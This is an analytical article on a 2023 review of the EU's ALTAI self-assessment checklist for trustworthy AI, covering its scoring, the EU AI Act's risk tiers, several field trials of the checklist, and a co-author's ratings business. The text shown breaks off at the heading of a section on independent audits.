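# Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham's Review of the EU Assessment List for Trustworthy AI

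## The EU checklist and its reviewers

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a voluntary checklist that organisations can use to judge whether their own AI systems deserve trust. A group of experts wrote it for the European Commission. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham reviewed it in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* on 9 March 2023. They concluded that the checklist was a real advance because it turned a debate about principles into questions about procedure. They also concluded that organisations could not tell from their scores what level would be appropriate for them, and they called for ratings that compare an organisation with its peers, as credit scores and car safety ratings do.

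Charles Radclyffe came to the subject from business. He read law at Cambridge and became concerned about digital ethics while running a data analytics firm, according to London Tech Week's speaker profile, *Charles Radclyffe*. IPE's *Charles Radclyffe* (2021), a conference biography, adds that he had been head of technology at Deutsche Bank Labs in London and head of AI at the fund manager Fidelity International, and that he co-founded EthicsGrade in 2020. EthicsGrade produced ESG ratings, which grade a company's environmental, social and governance conduct or risks and are sold mainly to investors. Grady (2023) interviewed him as its chief executive in *5 Q’s with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*, the month the review came out, and described the company as an Amsterdam ratings agency focused on AI governance.

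One of the three people recommending ratings therefore ran a business that sold them. The review lists only academic affiliations, not EthicsGrade. The first is the University of Bristol's School of Engineering, and Radclyffe's link to the university was a visiting fellowship. Mafalda Ribeiro and Robert Wortham were at the University of Bath, listed under the Centre for Accountable, Responsible, and Transparent AI and the Department of Electronic and Electrical Engineering. Wortham had written in 2020 about transparency in robots and its role in trust. Bath's entry for the review lists UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, as Ribeiro's funder.

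### From expert group to checklist

The European Commission created the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to support its AI strategy. The group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 it presented the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which included an early list of assessment questions, and that June it began collecting comments on the list. The home page of the group's online tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes three channels for comments: a survey, in-depth interviews with European organisations, and the AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for people with a stake in AI. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

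Their comments concerned the feasibility of the exercise, its content and structure, and its relation to existing rules and good practice. The group responded by shortening the list and wording the questions more plainly and consistently. It also let users skip questions that did not apply to them and distinguished more clearly between legal requirements and its own recommendations. It presented the final list on 17 July 2020 and has since disbanded.

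ALTAI is voluntary and has never had legal force. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a blog post published the same week as the list, pointed out that the list had no certification scheme, so companies had no formal way to show that they followed it. Organisations may add or ignore questions depending on their sector. The EU later passed an AI Act that reflects the same requirements and is binding.

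The checklist exists as a document, with the questions, explanatory notes and a glossary, and as a web-based version. Barry O'Sullivan and his team built the web version at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, Ireland, with support from Science Foundation Ireland. Radclyffe and his co-authors describe it as a prototype, intended partly to show companies what such a list could do for them. It is still in use. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud used the public website for their September 2026 study, *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*.

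### Three pillars and seven requirements

The 2019 guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with the laws that apply to it, and an ethical one respects ethical principles and values. A system must also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because even one built with good intentions can do damage if it fails. Radclyffe and colleagues treat these properties as separate areas of governance that call for different work. In their view, lawfulness needs a suitable legal framework, which industry should help to shape. Ethics needs ways of hearing from the people a system affects, and robustness needs risk analysis and technical standards.

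The guidelines leave the lawful pillar aside, as Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, and nobody should read them as legal advice. Some ALTAI questions touch on legal duties such as data protection, but a good result is not evidence that a system is legal.

After the pillars, the guidelines set out four ethical principles, including fairness and the prevention of harm, and then seven requirements. ALTAI has one section for each requirement. (The 2023 review calls the requirements "principles", a term the guidelines use only for the four above.) The table gives the number of main questions in each section and one example question, shortened. The question counts follow the numbering that Borg and colleagues used when they applied the list to driver-assistance software.

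| Requirement | What the section covers | Main questions | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Effects on people's autonomy; human control of the system | 11 | Is there a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, safety, accuracy, reliability, fall-back plans | 21 | Did you red-team or pen-test the system? |
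| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; quality of data and access to it | 6 | Did you set up a way to flag privacy issues? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, communication with users | 5 | Did you explain the system's decisions to its users? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, participation of stakeholders | 10 | Did you consider whether the data represent the system's users? |
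| Societal and environmental well-being | The environment, work and skills, society and democracy | 8 | Could the system de-skill the workforce? |
| Accountability | Auditing, risk management, redress | 8 | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

Some of this vocabulary comes from engineering, such as "red-team" and "pen-test", which mean to attack a system deliberately to find its weak points before somebody else does. The section on oversight distinguishes several arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and monitor the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity more widely and can switch it off.

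The questionnaire has 69 main questions, many of which have sub-questions. In a copy of the official text on Issuu, the last three sections have 27 sub-questions in addition to the 26 main questions that Borg and colleagues counted. The review ranks the section on diversity second by number of questions, although the section on human agency has one more main question. The ranking probably includes sub-questions, since diversity has 15 of them, which bring its total to 25. The review also misprints "representativeness" as "repetitiveness" in a diversity question about the users in the data.

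Most of the questions in ALTAI concern what a team has done rather than how well its system performs. In the part of the list that Issuu reproduces under general safety and accuracy, five main questions deal with accuracy. They cover data quality, how the team monitors accuracy and how it tells users what accuracy to expect, but none requires a figure. For fairness, a team supplies its own definition, then answers whether it considered others, whether it consulted the affected communities and whether it measures the result. ALTAI sets no pass threshold, so the same questionnaire can be used for a chatbot or a braking system, and the people filling it in decide what is good enough.

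### How the online tool works

On the tool's *Fundamental Rights* page, the High-Level Expert Group on AI tells organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before starting the questionnaire. A FRIA checks whether an activity could harm rights protected by the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group suggests questions about discrimination, children's rights, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly. The 2023 review criticises the tool for not scoring the answers.

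Next the organisation assembles a team. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mix of the system's designers and developers, data scientists, procurement staff, the employees who will use the system, legal or compliance officers, and managers. The team then works through the seven sections, using a side menu to move between them. The questions come with examples and a glossary, and some answers add or remove further questions. Depending on the question, users choose from a set of options or type in text. They cannot choose "don't know", so a team that lacks information has to guess.

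The colour of each question marks its function. White questions are about what the system does, such as whether it interacts with people or guides their decisions. Answers to blue questions feed the recommendations that users receive at the end. These recommendations can correspond very directly to the questions. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, ran the tool on three trials of AI in the care of older people. It advised two of them to set up mechanisms for flagging privacy issues, which their answers in the privacy section had shown they lacked.

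Red items are different in kind, because here the users grade themselves. At the end of each section they rate how well their organisation complies with the requirement, on a scale with five labels:

- 0: non-existing
- 1: completely inadequate
- 2: almost adequate
- 3: adequate
- 4: fully adequate

Published accounts disagree about this scale. Rajamäki and colleagues give the marks and labels above, from 0 to 4, but a policy brief by ETAPAS, an EU project on technology in public administration, gives a range from 0 to 5. The available sections of the official list, on diversity, well-being and accountability, do not settle the matter because they contain only questions and notes; the marks belong to the online version. The range from 0 to 4 is much more likely, because Rajamäki and colleagues label every mark, the ETAPAS brief mentions its range only in passing, and the highest scores in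 the charts that Tokas and colleagues published are about 4.

When the team has finished, the tool draws a radar diagram, which the review calls a spider diagram, with one axis for each of the seven requirements. A score of 0 lies at the centre and higher scores lie further out. The tool joins the seven points into a shape, so an organisation that gave itself 4 for privacy and 1 for accountability would see the shape extend further along the privacy axis. The charts in the 2026 study show values between whole marks, such as 1.5, which suggests that the tool combines several ratings within a requirement, perhaps by averaging them, though the instructions give no formula.

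Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham complained that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the final scores, or what happens to the text they type in. The colour code at least partly explains this. Blue answers produce the recommendations, and the scores on the chart are the organisation's assessment of itself. The instructions do not indicate that the tool checks the scores against the answers. If it does not, a team could report a dozen missing procedures, receive a dozen recommendations, and still give itself a 4.

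The High-Level Expert Group on AI says the ALTAI results are "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement". Its members do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses that follow from relying on the results. The scores and recommendations are confidential and go only to the organisation that filled in the questionnaire, so it has no other organisation's results to compare with its own.

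## What the authors concluded from reading the checklist

Radclyffe and colleagues based their verdict on an analysis of the online tool, its questions and the expert group's documents, and on comparisons with auditing and ESG ratings. They report no trial of the checklist on a real system, no survey and no data from users. Other researchers had already applied it to particular cases, such as driver-assistance software, but Radclyffe and colleagues wanted a general analysis for industry and for "proto-regulators", their word for public bodies that oversee AI before they have full legal powers.

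Reading the checklist supports some of the authors' claims better than others. Anyone who opens the tool can check that it does not score the FRIA, but the authors can only predict whether low scores discourage start-ups, because that depends on how companies behave.

### Four strengths

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham list ALTAI's move from principles to procedures as its first strength. Many organisations respond to worries about AI by adopting a statement of principles, and too often do nothing more. ALTAI includes questions about whether a team has a process for monitoring the system's goals, a way to flag privacy problems, or a plan for outside audits. Reading these questions is enough to see this strength.

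Radclyffe and colleagues also credit ALTAI with proving that a review of governance can produce a measurable result, and they call the tool objective. Other ESG topics, such as carbon emissions and gender pay gaps, are measured in numbers, whereas people disagree about what is ethical. "Objective" is too strong, because users score themselves and two teams with identical procedures could choose different numbers. The numbers do help a team compare this year's self-assessment with last year's.

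The third strength is breadth. The authors think ALTAI covers essentially all the issues apart from the FRIA, and they would add only a question about competition, such as whether a system tilts a market in its owner's favour. In their conclusion they go further and call the scope broad enough to "neutralize most vectors of concern". But a team can answer a question about bias and still have a biased system. The authors also count lawfulness among the aspects the questions cover, although the guidelines behind ALTAI leave the lawful pillar aside.

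Finally, ALTAI gives organisations a place to start. The authors say people at AI governance events often ask where to start, and they consider the tool's recommendations more useful than the radar diagram, which attracts most of the attention. This is plausible, because the recommendations name specific actions.

### Six weaknesses

The criticisms take up more of the review than the praise:

- ALTAI holds organisations of every size to one standard.
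- It makes no allowance for how far an organisation has adopted AI.
- It has no risk weighting, meaning that it does not ask for stronger safeguards where a failure would do more harm.
- It recommends a FRIA but leaves the result out of the scores.
- Organisations mark their own work.
- They cannot compare their results with those of their peers.

### Company size and experience with AI

An international corporation has the money to govern its AI well, so Radclyffe and colleagues expect more of it than of a start-up, but the radar diagram plots both on the same scale. A start-up might earn low scores that are appropriate for its stage, decide not to publish them, and miss a chance to win trust by being open.

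This worry is much weaker because the High-Level Expert Group on AI made the results confidential. A start-up that fears embarrassment can use the checklist and show nobody. The problem would return if publication became normal, because customers might then assume that a company that didn't publish had scored low. The authors do want AI systems to carry labels eventually, and they advise companies to gain experience before governments make it compulsory to display results. Their worry is a good objection to such a scheme, but it doesn't explain well why a start-up would avoid using the checklist privately.

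They also argue that using ALTAI protects a company whatever its system scores. If a system with low scores fails, the company can say it knew about the weakness and was working on it. If the scores were high, it can say it did everything anyone could reasonably expect. The first defence is optimistic, because a customer harmed by the failure could treat the low score as proof that the company knew about the problem and sold the system anyway.

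The authors contrast a Big Tech company with a global enterprise that is making its first experiments with AI. The Big Tech company's AI is central to its business and reaches a great many people, so the authors see little excuse for it to score below the maximum on any requirement. The enterprise may only be exploring datasets or testing a proof of concept. The authors say it needs some governance, but that fear of low scores might deter it from using the checklist at all.

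This example conflates experience with reach. A proof of concept that no customer uses can do little damage, which is a good reason to ask less of it. Inexperience alone doesn't justify asking less; if anything, a company that has never run an AI system should take more care with its first one. Without the difference in experience, the criticism is an argument for risk weighting.

Another problem with grading by type of company is that ALTAI, according to its home page, assesses an AI system, and one company may run dozens of systems with very different risks. The instructions make this slightly less clear by having users rate their organisation's compliance. Organisations may also add or ignore questions, so they can use a shorter list for a small experiment. This partly answers the complaint about newcomers, but two organisations with the same score may then have answered different questions.

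### The airline example

Radclyffe and colleagues want the assessment itself to include risk weighting, and reject handling it as a separate exercise. As support, they argue that an AI system that allocates seats on an aeroplane needs an entirely different level of governance from one that controls the flight.

Some invented numbers show the difference it would make. Suppose both systems score 2 out of 4 for technical robustness and safety, which is enough for the seat allocator, but the flight controller needs 4.

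| System (invented figures) | Score | Score needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat allocator | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flight controller | 2 | 4 | 2 |

ALTAI would plot the airline's seat allocator and flight controller at the same point on the chart. Risk weighting would show the airline that the seat allocator can be left alone but the flight controller needs serious work.

The example also shows a conflict between two of the authors' demands. If a start-up with ten employees built the flight controller and ALTAI excused small firms one point, the start-up would need only 3 and its gap would shrink from 2 to 1, but the aircraft would be just as dangerous. Leniency for small firms is harmless when the system is a seat allocator, but with a flight controller it endangers passengers. When the two demands conflict, risk should take priority.

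A system's risk also varies from one requirement to the next. A seat allocator that regularly put wheelchair users far from the accessible toilet would not endanger anyone's life, but it would still need a good score for fairness. A flight controller might handle almost no personal data and need only a low score for privacy. A single risk level for the whole system would not account for these differences, and neither would the authors' suggestion that Big Tech should score the maximum on everything.

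ALTAI does give some consideration to risk, although the authors say it gives none. One of the sample questions they reproduce is whether the team defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each use of the system. However, the answer does not change the score the team should aim for.

The instructions also do not specify what "adequate" safeguards should be adequate for. A team might reasonably take the word to mean adequate for its own system. The seat allocator's team would then give itself a 3 or 4 for the same safeguards that earn the flight controller a 1. The scores would already reflect risk, but only as each team judges it, and nobody looking at the chart could tell how the team had interpreted the word. The authors do not discuss this ambiguity. Risk weighting would need somebody to set the required levels in advance, and they do not propose who should do it or how.

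### Self-marking and peer comparison

Radclyffe and colleagues accept that self-assessment is appealing because it is simple and cheap, but they object that it departs from the basic auditing norm that people should not assess their own work. An independent assessor can also suggest improvements that an organisation would not think of. The authors expected that EU regulation would need the support of auditors and rating schemes to succeed.

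Their last criticism is that the checklist doesn't show a company how it compares with its peers. They consider this the most useful problem to fix because they think peer comparison would partly offset the others. They argue that a company can judge how urgently to act from how it compares with its competitors, but not from its distance from an "arbitrary standard", which they called "objective" a few paragraphs earlier. They point to credit scores, car safety ratings, academic grades and ESG analysis, which begins by checking whether an issue is material, meaning that it matters enough to a company or its stakeholders to count in the company's rating.

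Materiality is an argument for risk weighting rather than peer comparison, because it concerns how much an issue matters, not how well other companies handle it. Peer comparison can also mislead where risk is high. If every maker of flight controllers scored 2, a company with a 2 would be average but still two points short of what its passengers need. Peer comparison would show a company what others have achieved, but someone would still have to decide what is safe enough.

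### Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers have since made such decisions for many kinds of AI. The AI Act sorts systems by risk, and the European Commission describes four levels. The high-risk level has two rows below because its rules start on two dates.

| Risk level | Examples | What the Act does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Bans the practice | 2 February 2025 for eight practices, 2 December 2026 for a ninth |
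| High, in listed areas of use | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | Requires risk management, good data, logs, documentation, human oversight and robustness | 2 December 2027 |
| High, in regulated products | AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Sets the same requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires disclosure or labelling | 2 August 2026 |
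| Minimal or none | Spam filters, video games | Adds no rules | – |

The ninth ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission announced its start in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban and the later dates for high-risk systems come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. High-risk rules for the listed areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The Commission proposed tying the new start date to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems of a type already on the market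 before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Act would classify the airline's two systems differently. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for convenience or service efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. A seat allocator would normally be excluded on this basis and probably belongs in the minimal tier. The exclusion doesn't cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, so it might not apply if the allocator also helped to balance the load on a small aircraft. A flight controller is clearly a safety component, but the European Union regulates aviation through a separate law. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules for such components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

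The Act therefore does what the authors asked for on risk, though more coarsely than their argument suggests. It puts a CV sorter and a surgical robot under the same headings and adds no requirements for a spam filter. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems in use fall into the minimal-risk tier. A voluntary checklist is still useful for those systems, since a seat allocator can treat passengers unfairly without being high-risk.

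The European Union found a better compromise for small firms than a lower standard. Small and mid-sized companies may submit simpler technical documentation, and a provider can scale its quality management to its size. But every provider must still meet the degree of rigour and level of protection that the Act requires, so a start-up's flight controller in the invented example would still need a 4.

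### The fundamental rights assessment

Radclyffe and colleagues observe that private companies rarely do a FRIA, since one usually accompanies new legislation, and that a tool meant to make things easier for industry might have included it. They argue that a failed or missing FRIA should have a large effect on the result because violating fundamental rights is serious. They call the FRIA's absence from the scores an urgent oversight that the next revision should correct. They do not say who would make that revision, and they advise companies to send feedback to the expert group even though they note that it had disbanded.

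They also don't explain how the score should change. Subtracting points would be a poor solution, because good marks elsewhere could offset a violation of rights. It would make more sense for the tool to withhold the results until the team has completed the FRIA and dealt with any serious problems it found.

The AI Act requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

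The duty has large exceptions. It applies only to systems in the listed areas of use, and it excludes safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*. A private retailer that sorts job applications with AI uses a high-risk system but does not have to carry out an FRIA.

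A deployer with this duty must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face, and set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment. The EU's Omnibus now lets deployers refer to or copy in relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules for the listed areas.

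The Act reaches fewer organisations than ALTAI but gives the FRIA legal weight. In one respect, it does not go as far as the authors wanted. The authority receives an account of risks and precautions, but Article 27 sets no score or pass mark, so a deployer cannot "fail" in the sense the authors had in mind.

### The review's forecast of regulation

The review doesn't mention the AI Act, even in draft. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, almost two years before the review came out, according to the European Parliament's *EU AI Act* and the Council of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence*. Radclyffe and colleagues cite the Commission's 2020 White Paper and two responses to it. They present the choice between a simple high/low risk scheme and a finer one as an open debate, although the Commission had already published a draft that sorted AI by risk. They probably wrote much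 of the paper in 2020 and updated it only in places, since they mention a consultation that finished "earlier in 2020" but also cite news from late 2021.

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham also suggest that if AI regulation moved at the speed of web regulation, enforcement would begin only in the mid-2030s, but their own dates point to 2030. They measure web regulation from the invention of the cookie in 1994 to May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect, which is 24 years. For AI, they count from a 2006 paper on deep learning by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and 24 years after that is 2030.

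The comparison is loose, because the EU had a data protection directive from 1995, long before the GDPR. The AI Act also arrived sooner than the pace of web regulation would suggest. Its first bans applied 19 years after Hinton's paper, and even with the Omnibus delays, the last date for its high-risk rules is August 2028, 22 years after the paper.

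## What happened when teams used the checklist

The best evidence on how much ALTAI's scores depend on who fills it in comes from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. In 2026 Tokas and colleagues published four separate assessments of the same AI system, and the results differed widely.

### Four assessments of one recommender

The system recommends products on a Norwegian website where people buy and sell used goods. It uses information such as browsing behaviour, previous purchases and demographics. The company bought it ready-made and built it into the site.

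The three researchers, whose expertise covered human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, acted as analysts. They first studied ALTAI together. Each then tried the section on human agency and oversight, and they discussed the questions they had found unclear. After that, each completed the whole questionnaire alone. Two senior employees of the company, one in management and one in a technical role, filled in a fourth copy together.

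| Assessor | Transparency | Other requirement scores |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | 0 for diversity and fairness, moderate for privacy, low to middling for the rest |
| Analyst 2 | About 3 | About 1.5 for technical robustness, around 3 for most others |
| Analyst 3 | About 3 | 3.5 to 4 for societal well-being, about 3 for accountability, below 1 for diversity and fairness |
| Company | About 4 | About 4 for privacy, 1 to 1.5 for the rest |

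Tokas and colleagues concluded from the charts that inter-rater agreement was low. They gave no statistic, but the scores for transparency covered the whole scale. The assessors came closest to agreeing on technical robustness and safety, which they all marked low.

Missing information probably caused much of the disagreement. The analysts had no full description of the system's architecture and no documents on its training data, bias or security tests. The company's senior staff could not answer several questions about how the component worked. The researchers chose not to ask the vendor because they wanted to test ALTAI under the conditions that companies buying AI usually face. ALTAI had no "don't know" option, so the analysts had to enter their best guesses. One analyst could treat a lack of evidence as a failure while another assumed that the vendor had done its job.

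Unclear questions and different values could have produced the same spread, and the researchers could not separate the causes because all were present at once. The three analysts worked from much the same information, so unequal access does not explain why one gave transparency 0 and the other two about 3, but guesswork or different readings of the questions might. To find out, researchers would have to give several assessors full documentation of one system and see how much they still disagreed. Tokas and colleagues would still expect some disagreement on fairness and societal well-being, where people can weigh the same facts differently, but documentation should settle more of the questions about robustness.

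The study covers one system, and its three authors were among the assessors. The analysts worked alone, although ALTAI's instructions recommend a multidisciplinary team. Three mixed teams might have agreed more than the three specialists did.

The company called the list very thorough but found the exercise "very little useful" for judging the recommender's quality and functionality. The researchers' question about this was slightly unfair, because ALTAI covers trustworthiness, not how well a recommender picks products. The company also thought many of ALTAI's questions suited firms that develop their own algorithms.

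The analysts were more positive. They found that the questions helped them uncover and discuss concerns, and advise other teams to use ALTAI for structured discussion rather than for a definitive score. They thought its recommendations were relevant but generic. One measure in ALTAI, a "stop button", makes little sense for an online shop.

### Three health pilots

Rajamäki and colleagues were more positive in 2023. They tested ALTAI in SHAPES, an EU-funded project on technology for healthy ageing, and reported that the project's partners considered the tool reliable and easy to use.

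Three of the project's seven pilots qualified for the study. One used a smart mirror and fall sensors to support older people with cognitive decline. Another used cameras to track patients' movements during rehabilitation exercises at home. The third used phones and wearable devices to monitor the health of people with chronic diseases, including when they travelled. After each pilot's leader completed the online questionnaire, the researchers held a workshop with that pilot's partners to discuss the results.

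The partners called the tool "reliable", but this was their opinion rather than a finding about its scores. Only one person rated each pilot, so there was no second set of scores to compare, and that person also led the project.

The questionnaire was easier to use than its output, although some of the people filling it in asked for clarification. The partners found the recommendations long, repetitive and hard to understand, and had trouble working out from their scores what to improve. They wrote a replacement list meant to be simpler, but it still has 50 items.

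### Low scores without recommendations

A manufacturing case shows how confusing the checklist's output can be. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, Bousdekis, Foosherian and colleagues (2025) tested a voice assistant for quality control at the appliance maker Whirlpool. Workers testing finished appliances can ask it which defects are most common, or how many orders are likely to have a defect the next day.

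A team with business and technical backgrounds completed ALTAI for the assistant. Privacy and data governance scored highest. Human agency and oversight scored lower, as did societal and environmental well-being, but the tool produced no recommendations for either.

Bousdekis and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire was a poor fit. Some questions do not apply to every kind of system, and some offer no accurate answer, yet in their view the answers still affect the score. The colour code in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's instructions suggests a simpler explanation. Scores and recommendations come from separate items, so a team can give itself a low mark without giving any answer that triggers a recommendation.

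The reverse happened in the SINTEF trial, which supports this explanation. The company scored about 4, the maximum, for privacy and data governance, but the tool still recommended that the company consider the system's impact on the right to privacy and set up a way to flag privacy problems. If the tool lowered scores whenever answers revealed a gap, the company should not have scored so high.

Scores and recommendations are produced separately, which explains how a low score can appear without recommendations, but not why the Whirlpool team gave itself a low score. Questions that didn't fit the product may have contributed by leaving the team unsure what "adequate" meant for a voice assistant.

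The results from Rajamäki and colleagues' three pilots do not support their account that a high score goes with a high number of recommendations. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness drew the most recommendations of any requirement, 43 across the pilots, but transparency had the best scores. Technical robustness and safety had the worst scores, and two of the three pilots received no recommendations for it. A team that looks only at the chart can therefore miss problems that are evident in its own answers.

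### Questions that did not fit

Borg and colleagues were already complaining about poorly fitting questions in 2021, when they applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype, then under development, that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They answered on behalf of "Company X", a fictional supplier to a carmaker, and described what it would do about matters such as biased training data.

Two of the eight authors drafted the assessment, two more helped them refine it from an ethical perspective, and the other four checked it from the industry's point of view. They agreed on a single assessment, which is useful for judging the questions but not for measuring how much assessors agree.

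The team ruled out 18 of the 69 main questions, including all eight on societal and environmental well-being. It argued that a braking system deals mainly with the rest of the car and not with the driver, and that a supplier cannot tackle the wider effects of automated driving by itself. Borg and colleagues then proposed three revisions:

- versions of ALTAI for different stages of a system's life, such as design and operation
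- adaptations for particular industries, starting with examples from each
- a clearer structure with less repetition, since most questions on accountability overlapped with those on robustness or transparency

Five years later Tokas and colleagues were still asking for examples from particular industries.

The need for versions suited to different stages was even clearer in basic research. *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) reports on work with the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme in neuroscience and computing with more than 500 people. After an ethics review, the project had to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach turned ALTAI into an online survey, changing some questions and adding others, and analysed 115 responses.

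Of these respondents, 75 did not work with AI. Another 26 did, but said their systems were not "significant", which the survey defined as being designed to interact with humans in a way that may affect individuals or society. That left 14 people to answer the ethical questions.

Eight of the 14 respondents accepted that faults, attacks or misuse of their system could do damage. Many were vaguer about what to do about these risks. Several replied that the risks depended on how others would apply their work, or that the system was too far from a finished product to worry about. One respondent, whose project had no ethics mechanism, wrote that ethics had played no part in development because the team was only training a neural network.

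These answers show how easily a researcher can put off an ethical question when nobody yet knows what the system will be used for. Stahl and Leach also warn that a team could try to consider every possible consequence and never finish. They found little guidance in ALTAI on how likely a consequence must be before a team should act on it.

Their survey differed from ALTAI in important ways. Individuals answered instead of teams, nobody carried out a separate FRIA, and the survey did not produce requirement scores. Respondents decided for themselves whether their system was significant, so anyone who wrongly decided it was not skipped the ethical questions.

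### Is ALTAI an objective tool?

Radclyffe and colleagues described ALTAI as "an objective tool that can measure the results", but in the same paragraph they called questions about AI governance "inherently subjective". A measurement should give roughly the same result whoever takes it, but the four SINTEF assessments gave noticeably different results.

Tokas and colleagues caution against reading the charts as objective measurements. Stahl and Leach had already warned in 2022 that the word "trustworthiness" can suggest objectivity and hide the need for ethical debate.

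Results from one recommender don't show how much assessors would disagree about other systems. Assessors might agree much more about a well-documented system that a company had built itself. But none of these trials provides evidence of such agreement, so the only support for the claim of objectivity is that the tool produces numbers.

The evidence on self-marking is more mixed. The review's objection that organisations should not mark their own work seems right for transparency, where the company gave itself about 4 and one outside analyst gave it 0. But on accountability and societal well-being, the company gave itself much lower scores than Analyst 3 did. Whether an outsider would have raised or lowered the scores therefore depended on which outsider the company chose. Comparing companies on these scores would have the same weakness, since two companies could rank differently merely because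 different people had filled in the questionnaire.

The trials give more support to the review's praise for ALTAI's breadth. The company in Norway found the list thorough, and Borg and colleagues considered most of the questions relevant to a braking system. The trials also support the view that ALTAI gives teams a place to start, because its questions prompted useful discussion. Radclyffe and colleagues went too far in calling its recommendations "invaluable", since users in Norway found them generic and users in SHAPES found them hard to apply. The SINTEF, SHAPES and Whirlpool papers do not report whether anyone acted on a recommendation, so they cannot show that using ALTAI made a system more trustworthy.

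### How later papers use the review

Later researchers have mostly cited the review as background, and not always accurately. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) propose a method for checking AI ethics against users' requirements. They repeat the "objective tool" description without testing it and present it as ALTAI's major strength. They also cite the review for the criticism that ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations, although Radclyffe and colleagues had praised the tool's recommendations. The review found that earlier research lacked actionable advice about ALTAI.

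Rajamäki and colleagues follow the review closely, in places almost word for word. They repeat its call for auditors and rating schemes, and attribute its criticism about risk weighting to the SHAPES partners. Their agreement with the review is therefore weak evidence that users in the health pilots reached the same conclusions independently. They also write that ALTAI would let companies compare their results with those of similar companies, but Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham wanted this feature because the tool lacks it.

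Bousdekis and colleagues attribute their low scores to questions that do not apply to every system. They cite the review in that explanation, but it did not make this criticism. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, an overview of research on the subject, mentions the review only in passing, alongside ALTAI itself. Tokas and colleagues, whose results are the most relevant to the claim of objectivity, do not cite the review.

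## Ratings and audits as remedies, and EthicsGrade's record

Radclyffe and colleagues wanted outsiders, as well as the companies themselves, to judge companies' AI governance. They proposed ratings that compare companies with their peers, supported by independent audits. They also wanted governments to require ALTAI in public-sector AI projects, and companies to adopt it before the law required them to. Radclyffe's company, EthicsGrade, had been rating AI governance since 2020, so its record gives some idea of how such ratings work in practice.

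### Credit scores, academic grades and car safety

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham would rate companies against others of similar sophistication, or in the same location or area of application. They hoped these ratings would direct regulators to the most urgent problems, let companies show off good practice and show citizens where the risks lie. They thought credit scores, academic grades and car safety ratings succeed because each shows how a subject compares with its peers.

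This is a weak explanation of why those schemes work. A lender uses a credit score to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and a car's safety rating comes from crash tests with set procedures. People can compare two cars because both went through the same tests. Only academic grades depend on how peers perform, and only when examiners mark on a curve.

Lenders can also check their ratings against whether borrowers repay, and crash testers can check theirs against accident records. Someone who rates AI governance can find out whether a company has an ethics board, but would then need evidence that ethics boards prevent harm.

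Radclyffe had told TechRound that a company's credit rating stays the same from one agency to another, whereas ESG agencies assess the same company inconsistently. The review nevertheless cites both credit ratings and ESG analysis in support of peer comparison.

### Independent audits

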